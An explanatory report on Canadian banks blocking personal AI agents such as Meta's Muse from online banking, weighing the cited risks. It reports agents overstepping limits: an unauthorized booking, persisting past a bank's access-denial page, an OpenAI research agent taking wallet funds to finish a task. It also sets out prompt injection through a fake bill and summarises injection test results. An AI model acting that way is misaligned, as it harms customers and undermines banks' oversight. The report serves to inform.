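# Canadian banks' October 2026 block on personal AI agents in online banking

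## How does a personal AI agent get into a bank account?

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person, such as browsing the web, sending email or paying for things, with little step-by-step direction. Meta and OpenAI each launched one in September 2026. On October 27, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told staff and customers that it would block such agents from direct access to online banking. Within days, news outlets reported that BMO, CIBC and TD had taken the same position. The banks are targeting third-party agents, meaning those from a company other than the bank whose accounts they enter. Much of the dispute depends on how an agent logs in, including which computer opens the bank's website and where the password is held during login.

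### Muse and Dots

A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send. An agent can in theory handle the whole exchange by reading a colleague's message, working out a reply and sending it, as Ortutay (2026) explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. It uses the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, but with tools attached that let it act.

Meta's Muse comes up more than any other agent in coverage of the Canadian block. Meta launched it on September 8, 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and most of what it does is free. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists jobs such as booking travel, filling out forms and negotiating a lower bill. Muse keeps working on longer jobs after the user closes the app.

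Canadians had access within about six weeks. On an October 21 earnings call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in Canada and the US had set up Muse since the launch. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase was over $200. These are Meta's own figures. They combine the two countries and count people who set up an agent, so they don't show how many Canadians have given Muse access to a bank account.

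OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its rival agents, called Dots, on September 29. Each one has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Dots went first to the more expensive subscription tiers. On December 2, five weeks after RBC's announcement, OpenAI opened them to subscribers of the cheaper ChatGPT Plus. Dots can now also sign in to websites with logins kept in ChatGPT's Password Manager or in 1Password, a separate password manager, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*.

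### How an agent operates a website

Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, not on the customer's phone. Each user gets their own virtual machine, which works like a separate computer, and reaches it through the phone app.

From that machine, Muse can reach other services in two ways. One is a connector, a ready-made link to a particular service. Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice-president who works on Muse, wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta built each of the initial connectors with the service provider, using the provider's API. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program can use to get data from another or make it carry out a task. According to Sheasha, Muse can also write its own connectors for services that have an API.

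The other way is through a browser, which works even on sites whose owners have done nothing to accommodate agents. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, which presented an early agent of this type, described software that looks at a web page and interacts with it by typing, clicking and scrolling. The model looks at the current page, chooses one action, carries it out and checks the result, repeating this until the task is finished or it needs something from the user. Muse opens a browser and fills out forms, so it must do something similar. The website receives the clicks much as it would a person's.

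Meta runs a second program, Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse to check Muse's actions before they reach the internet. Muse cannot override it. Sheasha said it was needed because any agent will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads. The best-known form of this attack is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a page, email or document cause an agent to do what an attacker wants. SiliconANGLE reported that Sentinel compares each outgoing action with the permissions the user has already given and asks the user when none fits. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that lower-risk tasks go ahead without a new question if the user has already authorized them.

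Sentinel also treats reading and acting differently, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. For a bank account, read access lets an agent see data such as balances and past transactions, while write access lets it act on the account, for example by making a payment. The same distinction applies to email, where Muse's users can choose whether it may only read their mail or also send messages for them.

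### Paying a C$180 electricity bill

Take a hypothetical customer who messages Muse and asks it to pay this month's electricity bill, C$180, from a chequing account.

Muse might be able to pay the bill without using the bank's website. If the electricity company takes cards, Muse can pay with Link, a wallet from the payment processor Stripe, which generates a one-time-use card to hide the real card number. But many Canadians pay utilities through online banking, and this customer wants to pay directly from the account. The process for that varies by bank but is roughly as follows.

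If the customer has given Muse read access to email, it can find the electricity company's message about the bill and take the amount, the due date and the customer's account number from it. Otherwise it has to ask the customer for these details.

To reach the login page, Muse opens the browser on its cloud computer, goes to the bank's address and clicks "sign in". The bank receives the request from a machine in Meta's cloud, at a network address that the customer has probably never used before.

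Credentials, such as a password or a one-time code, prove to the bank that the customer is logging in. The customer can type the password into Muse's browser, or Muse can use one the customer stored earlier. At launch, Meta also promised support for 1Password so that Muse could use the customer's existing logins.

Meta says Muse uses passwords "without seeing them", which means that the language model never receives the text of the password. The agent runs in an isolated part of the virtual machine, and the services that handle credentials run outside that part. The password is still stored on a computer in Meta's cloud, even if the customer types it by hand, because the browser runs on that computer too. Meta has said that a later version will encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". The launch version presumably does not offer that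 much protection.

**Supplying the one-time code.** When someone logs in from an unfamiliar device, the bank usually sends a code to the customer's phone or asks the customer to approve the login in the bank's app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* does not explain what happens next. Presumably Muse stops, and the customer types in the code or approves the request. Similarly, OpenAI had its early agent ask for the user's confirmation before entering login details. But if the bank sends codes by email and Muse can read the customer's inbox, Muse may be able to fetch the code without the customer doing anything. If the bank offers to remember the device, later logins may not require a code.

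Once logged in, Muse can see whatever the customer would. The task requires one chequing account and one payee, but the first page after login typically shows every account, card and loan the customer has with the bank, and transaction histories and saved payees are a click or two away. Sheasha wrote that Muse sends "limited data" out of the virtual machine when the model needs that data to work. This presumably includes the content of any banking page the model has to interpret.

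Muse opens the bill payment form, picks the electricity company, the chequing account and a date, and enters 180.00. If the electricity company is not already a saved payee, Muse has to add it with the account number from the bill, and some banks will send a second code for that.

**Approval.** Muse will probably ask the customer for approval before the last click. Meta says Muse asks its user before taking a sensitive step, such as buying something, and a bill payment from a bank account is surely as sensitive as a purchase. However, the examples in Meta's launch announcement were purchases and emails, not bill payments or transfers. Muse also may not ask if the customer has already given it broad permissions, because Sentinel lets an action through when an existing permission covers it.

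Once the customer approves the payment, Muse clicks "confirm" and gives the customer the bank's confirmation number. Muse also records the payment in its audit trail of everything it has done.

The customer gave that approval in Meta's app. The bank received only a correct password, a correct code and a click on a button, just as it does when customers pay their own bills. It has no record of Muse's request or the customer's answer.

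### Three routes into an account

In this example, Muse acted in the customer's own session. A session is the period between login and logout when the bank's server treats every request from one browser as coming from the customer. Outside software can also access an account through screen scraping or an API. The three methods differ in who holds the password and whether anyone can limit what the software does.

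A personal AI agent can act in the customer's own online banking session. A cloud-based agent uses a password stored by the agent company or in a password manager. An agent that works in the browser on the customer's own computer may not hold the password, because it can use the session the customer has already logged in to.

The bank has no ready way to narrow this kind of access. A session allows everything the customer can do, both viewing the account and making transactions, and online banking has no setting that lets a browser pay the electricity company and do nothing else. Ordinary caps, such as a daily transfer limit, apply to the agent as they do to the customer. Finer limits, such as Sentinel and the approval messages, exist only on the agent company's side, and a bank that wants to rely on them has to trust Meta's description of how they work.

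In **screen scraping**, a company logs in with a customer's credentials and copies data from the pages shown. In the familiar case of a budgeting app, the customer gives the company a banking username and password, which it stores. Its servers then log in from time to time and use a script written for that bank's pages to collect balances and transactions. The company may promise only to read data, but the login would let it do anything the customer can do. The surest way for the customer to end the access is to change the password.

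Screen scraping and acting in the customer's session overlap. An agent that logs in with a stored password, reads the balance off the page and saves it is screen scraping. Agents go beyond ordinary scraping because they need no script for each bank and also carry out tasks in the account.

With **API access**, the bank provides a connection for other software. The outside app usually sends the customer to the bank's login page, where the customer enters the password and agrees to a stated list of permissions. The bank then issues the app a token, a string of characters that the app presents with each request. Only the customer and the bank handle the password. The token can be limited to one account, allow reading but not payments, or expire after a set time, and the bank can cancel it without the customer having to change the password. With a suitable API, the C$180 payment could use a permission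 limited to that payee.

Muse already has a link to bank accounts that looks like this, at least from Meta's end. When it makes purchases, it uses a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to people's bank accounts. According to a Ukrainian account of the October call, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), Zuckerberg said Plaid had not seen such activity with its connector on any other service. Muse connects to Plaid, which then connects separately to the bank. A go-between of this kind may use the bank's API if there is one and otherwise scrape the screen, so the customer's password may or may not end up with a third company.

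Meta seems to regard browsing by agents as a stopgap. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the same call that the company expects the market to move away from agents "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human", Osmonbekov reported. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for secure dealings between people's agents and businesses' agents. Shops have a motive to take part because they want the sale. A bank account can be reached through an API only if the bank has chosen to build one or is required to by open banking law, which lets customers direct their bank to share data with approved third parties. Much of the existing API access is read-only, and an agent that has to pay a bill from an account without a payment API must go through the login page.

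## What did the Canadian banks decide?

In about a week, RBC went from considering a block on Muse to announcing one on all third-party personal AI agents. BMO gave its position the day after RBC's announcement, and by the following morning news outlets were reporting that CIBC and TD were also blocking agents. Scotiabank said it would limit agents' access. None of this coverage reported a position from National Bank, the smallest of Canada's six big banks. In their reported statements, the banks gave almost no detail about how they would enforce these decisions.

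### From a possible block to a decision at RBC

Dave McKay, RBC's chief executive, said in a Bloomberg television interview in the week of October 19 that the bank was considering blocking Muse from accessing customers' information but had not made a final decision. At that point he was talking only about Muse.

Bruce Ross, RBC's head of AI, went further in an interview published on October 22, saying that RBC would not let agents such as Muse into its systems without sufficient safeguards (Chouiekh, 2026, *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents*). He also wanted RBC to be able to prevent unauthorized activity by agents and to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. RBC spokesperson Briana D'Archi declined to say what a ban would look like or which measures could keep agents out.

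RBC announced its decision on Tuesday, October 27, in a memo to all staff and an article for customers. McKay also posted about it on LinkedIn that evening.

Naim Kazmi and Erica Nielsen signed the memo. Nielsen runs personal banking, and Kazmi is Group Head, Technology & Operations. RBC's *Naim Kazmi* (2026) lists cyber security among his responsibilities. The fullest account of the memo is 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. According to this account, Kazmi and Nielsen wrote that RBC decided after a full security review of the technology and its capabilities, and that the decision was consistent with the bank's principles for responsible AI. They said that agents' access could create unacceptable risk for clients, and also mentioned legal liability.

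凤凰网 gives one phrase from the memo in English, "acting beyond customer expectations", as an example of what an agent might do. Even this phrase may not be the memo's exact wording, since RBC's public statements mostly call customers "clients".

Meta had launched Muse exactly seven weeks before the date of the memo, and only in the United States. Unless RBC had early access, it reviewed Muse in less than seven weeks. McKay was still describing the matter as undecided in the last full week before the memo.

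RBC gave fraud and consumer harm as the reasons for the block in its customer article, "Understanding third-party AI agents and your RBC banking", according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The article is with the cyber security articles in RBC's Money Academy, a collection of educational pages. Publishing an educational article does not by itself change the account terms in the customer agreement.

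McKay said in his LinkedIn post that RBC appreciates the time AI can save people, but that "nothing is more important than the security of client information". He added that "trust will matter as much as capability" if AI is to spread into the broader economy.

RBC spokesperson Jeff Lanthier had confirmed the memo to Bloomberg by 7:40 p.m. on October 27 in Toronto, when 凤凰网 reported the confirmation (7:40 a.m. on October 28 in Beijing). RBC's public confirmation is usually dated October 28, when Lanthier sent a statement to the Canadian Press, a news agency. Both times, he acknowledged that the decision might disappoint the small portion of clients who use these tools, but he did not say how many clients that was.

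凤凰网's conclusion that RBC had left no room for negotiation seems too strong. Five days before the memo, Ross had given the lack of certain safeguards as the reason to keep agents out, which implies that RBC might admit an agent that had them. McKay's post about trust also reads more like a condition than a permanent refusal. But RBC did not publish a test that an agent could pass, or a date for reconsidering the question.

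### What RBC's wording covers

RBC is blocking other companies' personal agents from "direct access to authenticated RBC digital properties", according to Lanthier's statement in *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (Canadian Press, published by BNN Bloomberg, 2026). These properties are the parts of RBC's websites and apps that require a login, including online banking.

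Suppose the customer who wanted Muse to pay a C$180 electricity bill banks with RBC. RBC clearly means to stop Muse from signing in with the customer's password. The wording also applies to an agent that works in the browser on the customer's own computer after the customer has logged in, because that agent also uses pages behind the login. RBC made no exception for read access, so the block applies even if the agent only checks that the account has enough money for the bill.

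The statement does not cover public pages, so an agent can still look up RBC's mortgage rates or find a branch without logging in.

If Muse pays the bill by card through Link, the one-time card number could be backed by an RBC credit card. RBC has to approve the charge, but Muse never enters an RBC website or app, so the block as worded does not cover this payment. It also does not stop Muse from reading the emails RBC sends the customer, or a bank statement that the customer downloads and shares with it.

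API connections are the least clear case. "Direct" access presumably means that the agent itself is in the account, rather than receiving data through a connection the bank provides. On that reading, an agent could still get RBC data through an API. But Muse's existing link to bank accounts runs through Plaid, which may be scraping the screen. If so, Plaid is in the customer's RBC account, though the agent is not. It is unclear from Lanthier's reported statement whether RBC would treat that as direct access.

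The block seems to include RBC investment accounts that customers reach by logging in, though the reported statements do not mention brokerage. RBC names online banking only as an example, and PYMNTS describes the block as extending to other RBC digital properties.

RBC's announcement refers to "personal AI agents" and leaves out the budgeting apps and other services that already rely on screen scraping, so these can presumably carry on. Chouiekh reports that some of the big banks forbid scraping in their terms of service but have mostly avoided blocking it outright because so many customers depend on the apps. Leaving the apps out gives RBC a practical problem, because an agent with a stored password logs in much the same way as a budgeting app does.

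### The other banks

A bank that says it is "blocking" agents could mean that it detects an agent's session and refuses or ends it (a technical block), or that its customer agreement forbids using an agent or sharing credentials with one (a contractual prohibition). A bank with only a contractual prohibition might not notice the agent at all. Advice to customers is weaker still, because it leaves the decision to them.

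News outlets used "block", "ban" and "disallow" for the same decisions, so their verbs are a poor guide to which of these a bank meant. For CIBC, TD and Scotiabank, the most detailed account is again in Chinese. *加拿大多間銀行禁止 AI 代理存取客戶帳戶 提醒切勿向 AI 透露密碼* (2026), from the broadcaster TVB USA, relays the answers that the banks gave to CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. In English, *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) gives one description for all four banks. The table quotes English wording where a report attributes it to a particular bank and paraphrases the rest.

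| Bank | Position public by | What the bank said | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBC | October 27 | It will block third-party personal AI agents from "direct access to authenticated RBC digital properties" (BNN Bloomberg) | Says "block", which suggests a technical block; no method given |
| BMO | October 28 | It "does not permit AI agents to access its digital properties or execute transactions" (BNN Bloomberg) | A prohibition; no mention of a technical block |
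| CIBC | October 29 | It will bar third-party agents from direct access to customers' accounts (TVB USA) | Unclear whether technical or contractual |
| TD | October 29; own article November 4 | It will bar third-party agents from direct access to customers' accounts; customers should never give an agent their password (TVB USA) | Unclear whether technical or contractual, plus advice |
| Scotiabank | October 29 | It will limit agents' access to its banking platforms while it monitors concerns (TVB USA) | A partial restriction of unknown form |
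| National Bank | None reported | The Canadian Press was awaiting comment on October 28 (BNN Bloomberg) | None reported |

The wording from BMO's spokesperson, John Fenton, is broader than RBC's because it isn't limited to third-party agents, direct access or pages behind the login. Taken literally, it would forbid an agent to open BMO's public home page, which is surely not what he meant. A more realistic case is an agent that buys something from a shop with a BMO credit card. That agent would "execute transactions" without touching BMO's website, and it's hard to tell from one sentence whether BMO objects to that.

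Fenton also used the present tense, saying that BMO "does not permit" agents, whereas RBC "has decided" to block them. BMO may have been describing a rule it already had. If so, it was answering a reporter's question a day later rather than following RBC's decision.

CIBC's position is known only in outline. The Canadian Press was still waiting for the bank's comment on the afternoon of October 28, but by the next day CIBC was among the banks that had told CBC they would bar agents. MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) named it again on November 2. None of these accounts attributes a sentence to CIBC alone, so the table is not evidence that its policy matches TD's in detail.

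Scotiabank, the exception among the five banks that responded, tied its limits to a period of monitoring, so they may be temporary. The limits could stop agents from making payments but let them check balances, or they could stop only some agents. On October 28, Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* (2026) also distinguished banks that were banning agents from banks taking first steps to limit them. Lists of the blocking banks generally leave Scotiabank out.

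### When did TD decide?

Lagerquist named TD among the blocking banks on the morning of October 29. Forster (2026) makes it look as though TD waited eight days, writing in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* that TD "followed suit" on November 4 with an announcement similar to RBC's.

TD's position was public by October 29, and TD set it out in an article about AI agents on its own website on November 4. TD had not responded to the Canadian Press when the agency's report appeared at 2:55 p.m. on October 28. It then gave its position to CBC, and TVB USA relayed it on October 29 along with TD's warning about passwords. TD may have made the decision internally before making it public.

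The number of blocking banks also varies between reports. *Who decides what an AI agent can do with your money* (Potter, 2026) counted three big banks on November 5. Four is the better count, because RBC, BMO, CIBC and TD had all stated a position by October 29. *Canada’s Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts* (Strickland, 2026) listed the same four on November 12 and reported that all considered direct access a serious risk to clients' assets and data. None of the four was reported to have reversed its position by then.

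### Wealthsimple's different plan

Potter reported on November 5 that Wealthsimple, a Canadian online investment company that also offers everyday accounts, plans to let clients connect ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to their accounts in early 2027.

This conflicts with the big banks' position less than it seems to. Wealthsimple named two AI products and a launch date, so it presumably intends to provide the connection itself and decide what passes through it. RBC objects to agents that use the customer's login. A client of both companies could therefore have an assistant that Wealthsimple has connected but RBC doesn't allow to log in. RBC could also build its own connection later without contradicting its October statement.

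## Which risks did the banks cite, and how strong is the evidence?

The banks gave broad reasons for the block. RBC cited fraud, consumer harm, legal liability and agents "acting beyond customer expectations". TD warned customers about passwords, and BMO's spokesperson said only that its rule protects clients, according to BNN Bloomberg. None of these statements describes an incident. As of early December 2026, there was no documented case of a Canadian bank customer losing money through a personal AI agent.

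That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Muse had been available in Canada for only a few weeks when RBC acted, and a bank that can't tell an agent's session from a customer's may not know that an agent made a disputed payment. Still, most of the evidence has to come from outside Canada. MobileSyrup links the Canadian blocks to reports of unauthorized activity at US banks.

"Fraud" and "consumer harm" cover at least five different risks:

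- A thief gets hold of a password that the customer gave to an agent.
- An agent does something the customer didn't ask for, by its own error.
- An attacker takes control of a customer's agent through prompt injection.
- Fraudsters use agents of their own.
- The bank's fraud detection gets worse, because a machine's behaviour replaces the customer's.

### What agents reportedly did at US banks and brokers

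Five days before RBC's memo, Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that major US banks were detecting unauthorized agents in customer accounts. The sources said customers had generally given the agents both permission and their logins, so "unauthorized" here means that the bank had not agreed. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

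Mills doesn't say how many cases there were, how much money was involved, or which banks saw the independent behaviour. Wright (2026), in *Blindsided by AI Agents, Big Banks Scramble to Beef Up Security*, also noted how few concrete details there were. Bank executives called the situation horrifying, but the fears they described were about what an agent with a login might do.

The claim about agents acting independently is also hard to verify. According to Mills, many banks can't tell whether the user is directing an agent's activity in an account. These banks never see the user's instructions, so they have no good way to know whether an agent went beyond them. An agent that phones a call centre may be acting on its own, or its user may have asked it to get a fee refunded.

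Charles Schwab, a large US broker, is the only firm in these reports to give numbers. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on October 28 that a particular agent might try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" in a week and that Schwab blocks it (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). According to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження* (2026), Wurster had earlier told Bloomberg TV that the weekly total was in the dozens and had not reached the hundreds. That is very few for a broker with tens of millions of accounts.

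In the remarks Cohen quotes, Wurster talks about agents trying to log in. 凤凰网 gave a more alarming account, writing that Schwab was intercepting unauthorized agents that tried to move clients' money. But if Schwab stops an agent at the login page, it can't know whether the agent would have made a transfer or just checked a balance. The 凤凰网 account may combine Wurster's remarks about logins with his separate statement that Schwab won't let even the AI models it has approved move money, because the risk is too great.

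A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although it had begun blocking third-party agents. *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users' behalf* (Koh and Chee, 2026) reports that in Singapore, where Muse arrived in October, DBS had not observed any unauthorized access to customer accounts by such agents.

| Who reported it | What agents did | Number of cases | Money lost | Did the customer consent? |
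|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab's chief executive (Cohen) | Tried to log in to client accounts | 30 to 50 attempts a week by one agent | None reported | Apparently, since the agents came on clients' behalf |
| Unnamed sources on several US banks (Mills) | Operated inside customer accounts | Not given | None reported | Generally yes |
| The same sources (Mills) | Contacted call centres or appeared to act independently | Not given | None reported | Unclear |
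| Morgan Stanley (Mills) | Nothing "rogue" observed | None | None | Does not apply |
| DBS (Koh and Chee) | No unauthorized access observed | None | None | Does not apply |

Schwab's figure is also hard to convert into a number of clients. It leaves out any agents that Schwab failed to spot, but a blocked agent may try again several times for the same client, so 40 attempts could come from far fewer than 40 people. In *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, Barmann (2026) took Wurster's remarks to mean that the problem was not yet widespread, which seems right for Schwab at least.

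### Stolen passwords and leaked data

An agent company that stores its users' banking passwords is an attractive target because a thief who broke in could get many logins at once, then sign in and transfer money out. One-time codes should stop some of these attempts, but they offer less protection if the bank sends them by email and the thief has also taken over the agent's access to the inbox.

None of the reported incidents at financial firms involved a password stolen from an agent company. The nearest thing to evidence is an incident at Meta, which Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described from internal company posts. An employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it also gave him two bank balances, US$2,722.58 at Capital One and US$5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with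 Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared he was seeing someone else's information.

If he was right, Muse had mixed up data between users, which would be a serious failure for software that handles bank accounts. Muse may instead have made up the balances. Other posts described it giving made-up information about purchases, and language models can produce false figures that are exact to the cent. Employees also reported messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered, which would fit either explanation. The posts, as Reuters describes them, don't show which explanation is correct, and they don't mention anyone losing money.

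A clearer example comes from another post, in which Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read push notifications on Android phones. Banks send alerts, and sometimes one-time codes, as notifications or texts that appear on the same screen. Reuters does not report that Muse read a bank's code, but customers could expose banking information to Muse without ever connecting a bank account to it.

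Reuters published these accounts on November 18, and the post about the balances is also from November, so they can't explain RBC's October decision. They do support its chief executive's stated concern about the security of client information.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

The phrase in RBC's memo about exceeding customer expectations describes a loss that doesn't involve a criminal. An agent asked to pay the C$180 electricity bill could enter C$1,800, choose a payee with a similar name, or pay a bill the customer had already paid. If the chequing account held too little to cover the payment, the agent might also move money out of savings, which only some customers would want.

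Sam Higgins, an analyst at the consulting firm Forrester, said in a webinar that agents may use tools they shouldn't because "their goal is to get the job done", according to American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*. An incident at OpenAI fits this description. According to Wright, the company reported in October that an internal research agent had taken funds from a crypto wallet to finish what was meant to be a simple coding task. The funds had no actual value. Because this was a research agent, not a consumer product with approval prompts, the incident is better evidence of what such models can do under pressure to finish a task than of how often Muse would do it.

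Muse has also shown some persistence. When Koh and Chee's newspaper told it to access an existing account at OCBC, a Singapore bank that blocks agents, it first reached a page denying it access. It kept trying without further prompting until it reached the login page, then asked the user for her credentials. Many people would call that helpful, but it also means that Muse tried to get past the bank's refusal.

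Meta employees who work with the company's Muse AI agent told the company that it had taken actions they hadn't requested, including making an unauthorized booking, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026). These complaints can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many tasks Muse had completed for the employees.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports an error rate for the company's early browser agent. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the agent 100 everyday tasks, and it made 13 errors that would have caused the user some trouble. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five were irreversible or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before risky steps. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

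Those figures are nearly two years old and current agents are much more capable, so the error rate is probably lower now. The tasks also mostly involved things like email and shopping. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions rather than rely on confirmations for them.

Of the risks the banks cited, the risk that an agent will take actions nobody asked for has the most direct support. Agents from two companies have done this, but the evidence doesn't include a case in which such an action moved a customer's money out of a bank account.

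### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the agent works as designed but follows instructions that an attacker put in the text it reads. Suppose the customer's inbox contains a fake electricity bill with hidden instructions. The agent reads it along with the real bill and pays an account that the attacker controls. To the bank, this looks like any other bill payment.

Koh and Chee report that experts have warned of this risk with agents such as Muse. None of the incidents described at US banks and brokers involved the risk, so the evidence for it comes from tests.

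Evtimov, Zharmagambetov, Grattafiori and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Meta, built one such test, *WASP*. They gave web-using agents ordinary tasks on private copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. The attacker could plant instructions in posts, like any other user, but could not change the site or the agent. The agents ran on models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on the model and setup, they began to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but carried out the attacker's whole plan in 0% to 17%.

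The gap between those two ranges is not very reassuring, because agents often failed to finish the attacker's task simply because they weren't good enough at using websites. An agent that can reliably pay its user's bills can do the same for an attacker, unless it has also become better at ignoring planted instructions.

There is some evidence that agents have become better at resisting prompt injection. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Three months later, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its attempts. The two tests differ, so their results aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic has an interest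 in reporting progress. But it also wrote that 1% still represented a meaningful risk. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked its agent from financial services websites, a restriction similar to the one RBC later imposed on agents in its online banking.

These tests make the danger to a bank account look larger than it is. A bank's pages, unlike a forum's, contain little text written by strangers, mainly payee names and the messages attached to transfers. Banks also have safeguards that the tests left out, such as a code for adding a new payee, a daily transfer limit and a review of unusual payments. The success rates apply only when an agent has already encountered an attack, which won't happen on most days.

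Other differences suggest that the real risk is higher. A personal agent that pays bills also reads email, and anyone can send the customer an email. An attacker can try thousands of inboxes, so even a 1% success rate could be profitable if each success yields a few hundred dollars. *WASP* used simple attacks written by hand, and a criminal would have a financial reason to put in more effort.

The tests show that the attack is possible and that companies have reduced its success rate without eliminating it. Banks would most want to know how often an agent in a real account will encounter an attack and lose money to it, but the tests can't measure that.

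### Fraudsters with agents, and fraud detection without a human to watch

Criminals could use agents to do work that now requires people. Gadi Mazor, chief executive of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, told American Banker that scam compounds in Myanmar employ hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them victims of human trafficking. With agents, the operators would no longer need to house or guard anyone. An agent could contact many victims at once, or try stolen passwords at many banks and drain any accounts it gets into.

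The evidence that criminals use AI is good, but there is much less evidence that they use personal agents in this way. Wright cites a report in The Information that a hacking group called CyberCartel used AI systems from Anthropic, SpaceX and others to steal data from hundreds of Latin American financial institutions. The group attacked the institutions themselves, and the account doesn't mention customers' assistants. Wealth Professional's *Would you let a bot trade your stocks* reports that the credit bureau Experian named agentic AI as a leading fraud threat in a forecast. Experian also cited US$12.5 billion in consumer fraud losses, but that figure covers all types of fraud in 2024, so it indicates how much is at stake but not what share agents will cause.

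A rule against customers' agents wouldn't bind a criminal anyway. The better argument for a block concerns detection.

Banks check how a person uses the site as well as whether the password is right. BioCatch's software records the user's login method, device and location, along with their typing rhythm, mouse clicks and the angle of their phone. It compares these with the customer's past behaviour to judge whether the user is the customer, a fraudster or a bot. A thief with a stolen password usually types and moves differently from the account's owner, and that difference can be enough to stop a transfer.

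When Muse logs in for the customer, it replaces nearly all of these signals. The device is a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and no one is holding a phone. If the bank treats this as suspicious, it will stop payments that the customer wanted. If it learns to accept such sessions, it loses much of its ability to detect a thief who uses the same kind of agent with the customer's stolen password, because both sessions would look automated.

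Cleber Martins of ACI Worldwide, a payments company, similarly warns in Wealth Professional that behaviour-based detection weakens when bots transact. He says this could lead to more first-party fraud, where customers make a payment themselves and then deny it. It would be hard to disprove a customer's claim that an agent made the payment. Mazor and Martins both work for companies that sell services to banks in this area, which is a reason for some caution about how large they say the problem is. EY Canada, the consulting firm, argues in the same article that autonomous AI could also improve fraud monitoring and reduce false alarms. That may well be true, but banks would still get no new behavioural data from customers who no longer log in.

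The difficulty would shrink if agents identified themselves. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, describes a small test with a website he had built for looking up UK bin collection dates. A friend in the US asked Muse to find a date. The site offered an API and another connection designed for AI models, but Muse used the ordinary web pages as a person would and did not declare itself an agent. The test covered only one task on one harmless site, but the result matches what a bank executive told Mills, that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to distinguish an agent the user has authorized from one that has gained access on its own.

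Schwab's count of blocked logins shows that detection sometimes works. This risk depends less on misbehaviour than the other four do. It comes from how the agents log in, and it grows as more customers use them, even if every agent follows its instructions. No one has yet published a measurement of how much more fraud a bank misses as a result.

### Does Meta's approval prompt answer these concerns?

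Neither the Canadian Press report on RBC and BMO nor 凤凰网's account of the memo includes a reply from Meta. In Koh and Chee's article, Meta responded to questions in Singapore about Muse's safety, saying that Muse will always ask for approval before making purchases or sending emails and that users can limit which phone apps it can access.

The staff complaint about an unauthorized booking casts doubt on the word "always." Both could be true if the booking was free and Meta doesn't count it as a purchase, but then the promise covers less than a customer might think. The limits on apps also help only people who know they need to set them, as the employee with the Signal reminder found.

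An approval prompt is most useful for catching an agent's own mistakes. A customer who owes the electricity company C$180 will probably notice a prompt to pay C$1,800. The prompt can't help with steps that Muse doesn't classify as sensitive, or with those that an earlier, broader permission already covers. Someone who has approved forty correct payments may also not read the next prompt closely.

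How well the confirmation prompt protects against prompt injection depends on what it displays. If it shows the payee's account number as the bank will receive it, a careful customer could catch the fraud, though few people have memorized their electricity company's account number. If it shows the agent's own summary, the customer may see "electricity bill, C$180" because the injection has misled the agent about the payment. Meta's separate checking program, Sentinel, should help because it examines the outgoing action. But if the user has given permission to pay bills, Sentinel may not be able to distinguish a payment to the wrong account from one to the right account.

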